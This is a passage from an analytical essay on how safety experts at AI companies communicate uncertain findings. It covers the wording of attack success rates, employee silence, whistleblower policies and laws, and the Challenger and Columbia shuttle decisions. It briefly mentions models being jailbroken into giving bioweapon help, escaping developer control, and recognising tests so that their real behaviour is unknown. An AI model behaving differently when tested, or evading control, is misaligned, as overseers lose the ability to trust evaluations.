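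The second version fixes the number but leaves out what it measures. An executive could take 8.5% as the success rate of a single attempt and worry far too much. If attempts were independent, the rate for a single attempt would be only about 0.6%, which gives roughly an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts (1 − 0.994^15). Or he could take 8.5% as the chance that any attacker will ever succeed and worry far too little, since on the same assumption an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 69% chance.

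The experiments favour the third version, though they support some parts of it more than others. The climate study supports putting the word and the number together. Vivalt and Coville's work supports including the count of attacks, and van der Bles and colleagues' work suggests that adding a numerical range around the 8.5%, if the testers can supply one, would reduce trust only slightly. None of these studies tested the condition about 15 attempts. The reasons to include it are the arithmetic and the sharp change in Astra's results when testers changed the setting.

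The third version is also about three times as long as the others. If a summary has space for only one line, "8.5% for an attacker with 15 attempts" keeps the most important parts.

### From tax letters to a release decision

How far these results apply to an AI company depends on what the researchers measured. The findings about understanding probably apply best, because an executive interprets "very unlikely" much as anyone else does. Expertise seems to offer limited protection against bias. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between policymakers and researchers, or between either group and online workers who knew much less about the subject.

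The effect on trust is less certain. Unlike a newspaper reader who sees a range around the unemployment rate, a chief executive with a release date has a reason to want a particular number, and may treat an honest range as permission to pick the convenient end. On the other hand, he deals with the same safety lead month after month and can learn whether her ranges are reliable, which a reader of a single article can't do.

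The findings on whether people act on a message are the least likely to apply to AI safety advice. The Brazilian mayors heard about a cheap policy that would raise money, but an executive who hears about a limit may have to give up months of sales while competitors continue. The estimate of 10 points is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for advice to delay a release. Advice that resembles the letters, such as adding a cheap monitor or running one more test, could have as large an effect. The participants who moved money into research when the evidence was uncertain also had no deadline and were spending someone else's money.

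Decisions about AI models also offer less opportunity to learn than these experiments did. A programme such as school meals changes little between studies, so even a stubborn official eventually sees a pattern. An AI company replaces its model within months, and the executive has to judge how much of the old evidence still applies.

The missing experiment would be hard to run on the people who make these decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 42%, as in Brazil, researchers would need about 360 people in each group, but perhaps only a few dozen executives in the world decide whether to release a leading AI model. Researchers could instead recruit lower-ranking managers and ask them to decide on invented releases, with the condition attached to the test result in half of the files. That would show whether the condition improves understanding, but not necessarily how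 executives would decide with real revenue at stake.

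## What staff say about speaking up, and what contracts and laws allow

An expert can choose how to word a limit only if she feels free to raise it. It is hard to find out how many people at AI companies feel free to do so, because someone who is afraid to speak to her manager may also be afraid to answer a survey.

### What insiders at AI companies report

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to report a danger, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading developers. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that a large share of them didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap.

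One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned which of their staff had taken whistleblowing training, so a researcher who took the course to learn where to report a concern would have alerted her boss that she might have one.

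AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews, so readers can't tell how many people "a large share" represents. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably unhappier with their employer than their colleagues are. AIWI also used the findings to support a campaign. The interviews are good evidence that these fears exist at AI companies, but they don't reliably show how common the fears are.

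AIWI developed a survey with Coventry University to reach more people. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. It covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use. To keep outsiders from answering, AIWI includes trivial questions that only someone in the industry could get right, and it removes responses that contradict themselves. It plans to publish a report.

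The survey will have selection problems too. Staff with a grievance have more reason to spend fifteen minutes on it, while the most frightened may not risk it at all. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to spot fakes, and a nervous employee could well notice the contradiction. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. The survey may therefore be unable to test a prediction of the theory of organisational silence, that people in the same company will agree about whether speaking up is worthwhile.

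### Silence and optimism in other workplaces

Studies of other workplaces are older but give figures. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought was important. They most often feared being labelled troublemakers or complainers. Some worried about damaging a relationship, and others thought speaking up would make no difference. This is close to what AIWI heard, since most people worried more about their standing at work than about losing their job.

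Forty people is a small sample, and the "at least once" threshold is easy to meet, because most people with a few years' experience can remember keeping quiet about something. Many of the issues concerned pay or a colleague's competence, which are awkward to raise for reasons that have little to do with safety.

For *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007), Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed managers of software projects about the reports they gave to their superiors. The managers biased their reports 60% of the time, and they were twice as likely to make a project look better than it was as to make it look worse. Out of 100 reports, about 40 would be too optimistic and 20 too pessimistic.

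Snow and her colleagues found no significant difference in honesty between high-risk and low-risk projects. The gloomy reports also show that bias does not always hide bad news. A manager who exaggerates a delay may get more time or staff.

At an AI company, a finding usually passes through several people before it reaches the chief executive. If two of them independently biased their reports at this rate, only 16% of findings (0.4 × 0.4) would arrive as the researcher stated them. This is only an illustration, since safety leads are not software project managers. The survey also relied on self-reports, and the people who bias their reports most may be the least willing to admit it. Software delays eventually become obvious, which gives managers who know this some reason to be honest, whereas a flaw that makes a safeguard fail once in ten thousand uses may go unnoticed for years.

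### What the companies say about their own channels

Internal channels matter because most people seem to try them first. AIWI cites the 2021 report of the whistleblower programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Three quarters of the people who received awards had first raised the problem inside their organisation. The figure leaves out people whose company fixed the problem and people who gave up.

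In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, asked companies to describe their reporting channels. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, declined to answer the questions on whistleblowing. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave very different answers:

| Question | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the public read the policy? | No | Yes |
| Can investigators start work without management's approval? | No | Yes |
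| Can staff report anonymously? | No | Yes |
| Whom does the policy protect from retaliation? | Current employees | Current employees and contractors |
| Can investigators get help from AI experts? | No arrangement | Yes, from inside the company |
| Does the policy set deadlines for a reply? | No | No |

An xAI researcher who doubted a safeguard would have had to give her name to the human resources department. The department would then have needed management's permission to investigate, and had no arrangement for consulting anyone who understood the technical question. OpenAI's system looks much better on paper, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that its channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the complaint led to a dispute. OpenAI told the institute that staff could also go to a board member, its compliance chief or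 an outside third party.

xAI didn't list breaches of its own safety framework among the concerns its policy explicitly covers. OpenAI listed such breaches, but not misleading statements to outsiders about what its AI can do. That omission affects a researcher who thinks a system card overstates a test result, although she could probably raise it as a general safety concern, which OpenAI's policy does cover.

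These are the companies' descriptions of themselves. AIWI found that six developers, including Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, said they had a policy, but only OpenAI had published its own, so outsiders can check only OpenAI's description against a published document. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second to publish. None of the six published what happened to the reports they received.

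AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, what came of them, and how many of the people who made them later left. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, and would not in itself be good news. A 2020 George Washington University study, which AIWI cites, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies and found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. The reports may not have prevented anything, since well-run companies may be better at both encouraging complaints and avoiding legal trouble.

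### Shares in exchange for silence

A policy that invites staff to speak up does little good if their contracts penalize them for it. A confidentiality clause forbids sharing private information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it uses only public facts.

In 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign both kinds of clause or lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the terms would have barred them from criticising the company for life. Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. (Koch founded AIWI.) After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove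 the terms from future contracts.

A court might have refused to enforce such a contract against someone who was warning the public about a danger, but the contract can deter employees from speaking without going to court. An employee with $2 million in shares who thinks there is only a 10% chance of losing them by speaking would face an expected loss of $200,000, before legal fees, and almost all the benefit of her warning would go to other people.

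In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise. Lawyers for some OpenAI staff also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke its rules.

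In July, further reports said that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to stop staff from going to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October. The following year, it told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public statements but not reports to regulators or within the company. It also said that it used non-disparagement clauses only where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

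OpenAI changed its contracts, but the law that had allowed the old ones stayed much the same. LawAI notes that in most places an AI company can still discourage most whistleblowing with a broad confidentiality agreement. A company might do this by accident if its lawyers choose the widest wording to be safe. Employees can refuse to sign, but few people turn down a job over a confidentiality clause.

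### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws were another problem for the 13 signatories. Most of these laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, but many of the things that worry AI safety experts are legal.

In an example from LawAI, a company's tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking, is extremely helpful to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. An employee who worked on the tests tells the government, and the company fires her. If the release broke no law or regulation, California's general whistleblower statute would not protect her.

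The usual remedy is to protect people who report serious danger as well as those who report lawbreaking. Illinois already does this for employees in every industry who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The federal law that protects civil servants uses a similar test.

Even this wording suits some warnings better than others. A tester who has watched a model explain how to make a nerve agent can describe a specific danger. A researcher has a harder case if she worries that the model recognises tests, so that nobody knows how it will behave in use. She is reporting that the evidence for safety is weak, and a company's lawyer could reply that missing evidence is not a danger. Many of the limits that AI safety experts have to convey are gaps in evidence like this one. The researcher's case is stronger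 if the company has publicly claimed more than its tests support, because she can then report that claim as false or misleading.

### What the statutes cover

Most staff at the leading American developers work in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. They can report it to a government agency or to someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it.

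California's SB 53, signed in 2025, adds protection for some warnings about lawful dangers. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI had criticized a similar list in an earlier version of the bill because it left out models that were very good at helping terrorists build ordinary bombs, and the final law leaves them out too.

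The final Act protects fewer people than the version LawAI examined, which covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The final protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude testers at outside firms such as Apollo Research and engineers on other teams who come across a problem by chance.

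"Illusion" seems too strong, though, because one California law, SB 53, widens what another, section 1102.5, covers. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking either rule now violates state law, so section 1102.5 should protect any employee who reports it, including the engineer.

SB 53 also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter. The quarterly briefing may be the most useful of these requirements, because the board hears a researcher's concern even if every manager in between would rather drop it. xAI and OpenAI answered the institute's questionnaire before these rules took effect in January 2026.

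The EU's AI Act applies the protections of the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. They can report to the company or to the authorities, and the EU has opened a secure online tool for reports about AI. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. It applies only to breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a careless assessment could be a breach. It is much less clear how far the directive protects a researcher who works in San Francisco.

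| Law | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | A breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, or inside the company |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or inside the company |
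| EU AI Act | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, not in force) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a specific danger, or weak security against theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or inside the company |

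None of the three American texts protects someone who talks to a newspaper, so the OpenAI and Anthropic staff who described unreleased models to Axios would have had to rely on other laws or on staying anonymous.

### What the federal bill would add

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would apply nationwide and cover the contractors and former staff whom SB 53 leaves out. It would protect someone who reports a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or limit how the harm could happen. It would also protect people who report security lapses that might let a thief or a foreign government obtain an advanced model.

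Under the bill, a whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue the employer in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. But much of an AI researcher's income may be in shares that she receives only if she stays. The bill doesn't specify whether those count as pay, so a court might have to decide.

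Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, including an agreement that forces disputes into private arbitration. Transformer describes how Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical book about the company. The bill wouldn't have helped her promote the book, but it would stop an employer from using such a clause to keep a retaliation claim out of court.

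The bill would also make it easier to prove why a company dismissed someone. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the bill's rules of proof, which come from a law for airline workers, an employee has to show only that their report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. California already uses a similar rule.

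The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker, showed no action since the Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced. This was despite a letter of support from 22 groups, described in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. The attempt evidently failed, because Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November, and no news of its passage had followed by December.

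If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That need not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

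Whistleblower protection could also become law as part of a broader compromise. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft from two House members, one from each party, that includes it alongside safety audits and incident reports. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years. Depending on the final wording, employees could gain federal protection but lose parts of SB 53, perhaps including the quarterly report to the board.

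### Why warnings stay out of writing

Even when the law protects an expert well, her company may prefer that she not put her warning in writing. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents. Suppose an AI agent leaks a bank's customer files and the bank sues the developer. Without a written warning, the developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the leak. But if a safety researcher had sent a memo asking for two more months of work on that weakness, the bank's lawyer would show it to the jury.

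Company lawyers therefore have reason to ask staff to call instead of writing, or to choose milder words. A 2008 General Motors training presentation advised employees to write "issue" instead of "problem" and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". US regulators made the presentation public in 2014, after the company had failed for years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated the delay for the company's board, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want them to.

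AI companies may well behave better than General Motors did. They publish a great deal about what their models do wrong, so fear of lawsuits has not silenced them in general. That fear probably affects recommendations more than measurements, because a failure rate is easy to overlook among hundreds of numbers in a table, but a jury would take "we should not release this" as evidence that somebody inside the company knew of the danger.

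Another common precaution is sending the warning to a lawyer as part of a request for legal advice, since courts usually let companies keep such messages private. Fewer people then read the warning, and the lawyer represents the company rather than the person who sent it. An executive may hear only the lawyer's summary, which is likely to focus on legal risk and may leave out how the test worked.

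The expert's own lawyer would probably advise her to put her concerns in writing instead. To win a retaliation case, she has to show that the company knew about her report before it punished her, and a dated e-mail shows this much better than her memory of a phone call. A manager who asks her to raise a concern only in conversation may not realise that he is also asking her to give up her best evidence.

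### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. LawAI, which supports stronger whistleblower laws, accepts that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would be a mistake. A company could get its rival's algorithms by hiring one of the rival's employees and calling the transfer whistleblowing. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. A public warning could also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

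Transformer reports that executives also fear companies could become unmanageable if anyone who lost an argument could take internal documents to the press. Such leaks would also discourage candid advice. A researcher who expects her rough notes to appear in a newspaper will write more guardedly, and her colleagues may stop inviting her to the meetings where people say what they think.

These are strong arguments against protecting every leak, but much weaker ones against protecting confidential reports to a regulator. They also don't justify keeping a company's whistleblowing policy secret, since describing who investigates complaints doesn't reveal any algorithms. One AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get these policies published.

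Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like ordinary whistleblower law, it doesn't clearly protect an expert who reports a danger that breaks no law. This gap could also weaken the federal whistleblower bill, which protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. If the expert needed to reveal a trade secret to explain why a safeguard fails, her employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the bill therefore didn't protect it. A court might reject that argument, but she would have to make the disclosure before finding out.

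LawAI proposes reducing the risk with a government office or hotline that can handle sensitive technical reports securely. If the law protected only reports made there, companies would have little reason to fear for their secrets. The expert would also be more likely to reach someone who understood why a clean test result had not reassured her. The bill that Grassley tried to pass in September would not create such an office.

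## What the record of other hazardous industries shows

After an accident, investigators can often obtain memos, question the people who wrote and received them, and compare what experts told decision makers with what happened. The loss of two NASA space shuttles left unusually full records of this kind.

### A seal problem that NASA learned to live with

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup in case hot gas got past the first.

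Engineers had known for more than eight years that the booster joint was weak. In a 1977 test it opened under pressure, although the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that it would close. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters, and Leon Ray, an engineer there, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed. In the first, he warned of gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

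From 1981, shuttle boosters recovered after flight sometimes had burned O-rings. Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings, but NASA and Thiokol responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Flights continued even after December 1982, when NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center stopped classifying the second ring as a dependable backup.

On a flight launched in January 1985 after a record cold spell in Florida, gas got past the first O-ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any flight so far. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the joints, suspected that the cold rubber had been too stiff to fill the gap in time. His colleague Arnold Thompson tested this by squeezing a ring between two metal plates and then moving them slightly apart. At 100°F the ring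 stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. In a real launch, the backup ring had little chance of sealing after the first third of a second.

In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that a failure could mean "a catastrophe of the highest order". Three weeks later, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters. Their paper described the lack of a good backup seal as "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to continue flying if the joints passed certain checks. An official at headquarters who only wanted to know whether to stop the flights could conclude from the paper that he didn't need to.

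### The night the advice changed

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that it would be about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. They telephoned Marshall about the problem before six o'clock. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought they were recommending a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed more work. Lovingood suggested alerting the officials above them, but Reinartz decided not to.

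On a second call that evening, Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that the data didn't justify the limit. His challenge was reasonable, because gas had also got past a seal on a flight with O-rings at 75°F, and a ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so and knew only that the cold was a move "away from goodness".

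Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for them and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, but each stopped when he concluded that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers agreed to recommend the launch. When Thiokol rejoined the call and announced this, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

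Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-ring issue resolved at his own level. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and launch director Gene Thomas testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas added that he would not have launched if he had known. That is weak evidence of what he would have done, because an official has good reason to say so after seven deaths, but it is much better established that the objections never reached the three men.

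The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed the recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

### Who had to prove what

In a normal review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, his team found itself trying to prove that they were not, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof of certain failure would have been wrong, because five of the seals held.

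Mulloy had no proof that the launch was safe, either. He stressed that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules. But 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound when AI tests find no failures, and none of those launches had taken place in such cold weather. When the evidence can't establish either danger or safety, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case.

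Not everyone at Thiokol noticed a reversal. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), who wrote their study with Boisjoly, quote Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, as saying the call felt much like an ordinary readiness review. But without a reversal, it is hard to explain why managers treated inconclusive data as a reason to launch.

NASA could postpone a launch, and had done so earlier that day because of crosswinds. But it had no temperature limit for the joints, and Mulloy objected to creating one the night before a launch. An AI safety framework is meant to prevent this kind of argument by setting the threshold before anyone has a release date to defend.

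### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. In his book *Visual Explanations*, he argued that the engineers had the right theory but never showed temperature and damage together for every flight. According to Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* (2012), their worst mistake was arranging the O-ring data by launch date instead of temperature.

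Tufte drew the chart he thought the Challenger engineers should have used, which plotted an index of O-ring damage against temperature. The 53°F flight scored 11 and the 75°F flight scored 4. He included the flights without damage because a comparison needs to show the conditions in which nothing went wrong. Tufte claimed that no one who saw this chart would have dared to launch.

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures in September 1985 but never received them. For the earlier flights, the engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only the two that scored 11 and 4. The chart also mixes O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, which can be quite different. On the January 1985 flight, the air had warmed to 64°F by launch while the rings were still at 53°F. The engineers also feared that a cold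 ring would not seal at all, which is not quite the same as damage, since a ring can seal and then burn slowly.

The Challenger engineers' main argument was that no shuttle had ever flown in such cold, so nobody knew how the seals would behave. A scatterplot adds little to that argument.

Boisjoly had an obvious stake in this reply, and it concedes that the engineers' presentation was flawed. It is still convincing about blame, because people can't plot data that others didn't give them. Tufte's general advice still holds, since somebody at NASA could have assembled the temperatures months earlier. But his claim that the chart would have stopped the launch seems much too confident. Mulloy could have objected that it mixed two kinds of temperature, and Aldrich and Moore, who were not on the call, would never have seen it.

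### How damage came to seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a gradual process at NASA that she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage they had not expected, analysed it and judged it tolerable. The shuttle then flew safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement, so the next case of damage looked less alarming. The engineers followed the rules at each step, and those who objected to the launch in January 1986 had accepted many of the earlier steps themselves. Vaughan rejected the popular story that NASA's managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

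The testimony fits this account well. The first chart Boisjoly presented that night came unchanged from an earlier briefing in Washington, and he said it set out the reasons for continuing to fly. In July 1985, Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. To him, a constraint meant presenting data at the next review showing that the damage was within past experience. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Marshall also did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it was not in the anomaly reports sent to Aldrich's office.

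AI companies could drift in a similar way if they judge each model mainly against the previous one. Each slight regression may be acceptable on its own, but five in a row can add up to a model that nobody would have approved at the start.

### Columbia and the last line of a slide

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

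Engineers saw the impact on film the day after Columbia's launch. According to the investigators' account, which Spaceflight Now republished, they wanted images of the wing in orbit to find out whether it was damaged, but they never got them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. This time the demand was circular, because they needed the images to prove it.

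Meanwhile, engineers at Boeing used earlier tests to estimate the damage. In the title of one slide, they wrote that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the calculations probably overstated how deeply foam would penetrate the shuttle's protective tiles. The main reason to doubt this was in the slide's last line. The piece of foam that hit Columbia had an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches of the foam in the tests. The engineers also used "significant" or "significantly" five times on the slide without a consistent meaning.

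The Board thought a senior manager could easily read this slide without realising that lives were at risk. It criticised NASA's slides so severely that Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, called the passage "astonishing". Many of the decision makers did not have the slide, since the mission's management team received only a short spoken summary of the analysis.

A clearer slide would have shown that the analysis was weak, but it would not have fixed the analysis. *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*, published in the Los Angeles Times the month of the accident, reported that members of the Board doubted Boeing's claim that it had used the worst case. One member asked why Boeing had apparently not considered that the foam might have been heavy with ice.

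The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated foam strikes on many earlier shuttle flights "without sufficient engineering justification". It also criticised the programme's safety staff for their silence. NASA had learned a great deal about O-rings from the Challenger accident, but it had apparently learned much less about the danger of treating a safe return as proof that damage was harmless.

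### Thirty people who blew the whistle

The engineers in both shuttle cases argued through internal channels while there was still time. The people studied in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) often took their warnings further. The paper covers 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries, picked at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields.

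They often could not find an answer, so many of their results are ranges. They counted every unclear case as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the upper.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | 90–93% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
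| Stood to lose social standing | 47–77% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Had their career harmed | 43–57% |
| Had their career helped | 17–30% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it to someone outside. Four received death threats. Of the four who sought anonymity, two later had their identities exposed.

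Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only whistleblowers who succeeded, and mostly famous ones. Their dataset therefore can't show why some people speak up while their colleagues stay silent, or why some warnings work. The figure for anonymity is almost certainly too low, because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. The figure for retaliation may be too high, since a punished whistleblower makes a better news story. Even a representative sample of 30 with a retaliation rate of 57% would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 74%.

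The whistleblowers' motives are also uncertain, because whistleblowers like to present themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts and looking at what each person stood to gain. Only a fifth of the cases were about safety violations, and fraud was slightly more common. A false invoice is usually easier for an outsider to verify than an inadequate safety test, so an AI researcher might find it harder to win support than these whistleblowers did.

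### Formal ways to disagree

Some organisations have a procedure for staff who think a technical decision is wrong, so that they don't have to choose between dropping the matter and taking it outside the organisation. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends the Differing Professional Opinions process of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power.

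An employee submits a disagreement, for example about a possible safety failure at a power plant, and three people review it, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can remain anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and can appeal if the panel's decision seems inadequate. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a resolution mechanism because somebody has to work through the disagreement, whereas leaders who receive a complaint through a reporting mechanism have little obligation to respond.

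Ray's memos about the shuttle joint went unanswered. A panel would at least have had to reply to him, but it would have been far too slow on the night before Challenger's launch, when about eight and a half hours passed between the Thiokol engineers' first meeting and the final recommendation.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. In a government AI project, she would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run briefly, but extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people. She admits that somebody could use this power for sabotage, and suggests that staff could instead request a pause and get a quick review.

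The argument for formal dissent is much stronger than the evidence that it works. Hastings-Woodhouse gives no figures for how many NRC employees have used the process or how often it changed the agency's position. She reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using dissent channels at government agencies, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. A surrogate may offer little protection in a small AI team, where colleagues can probably guess who ran the experiment.

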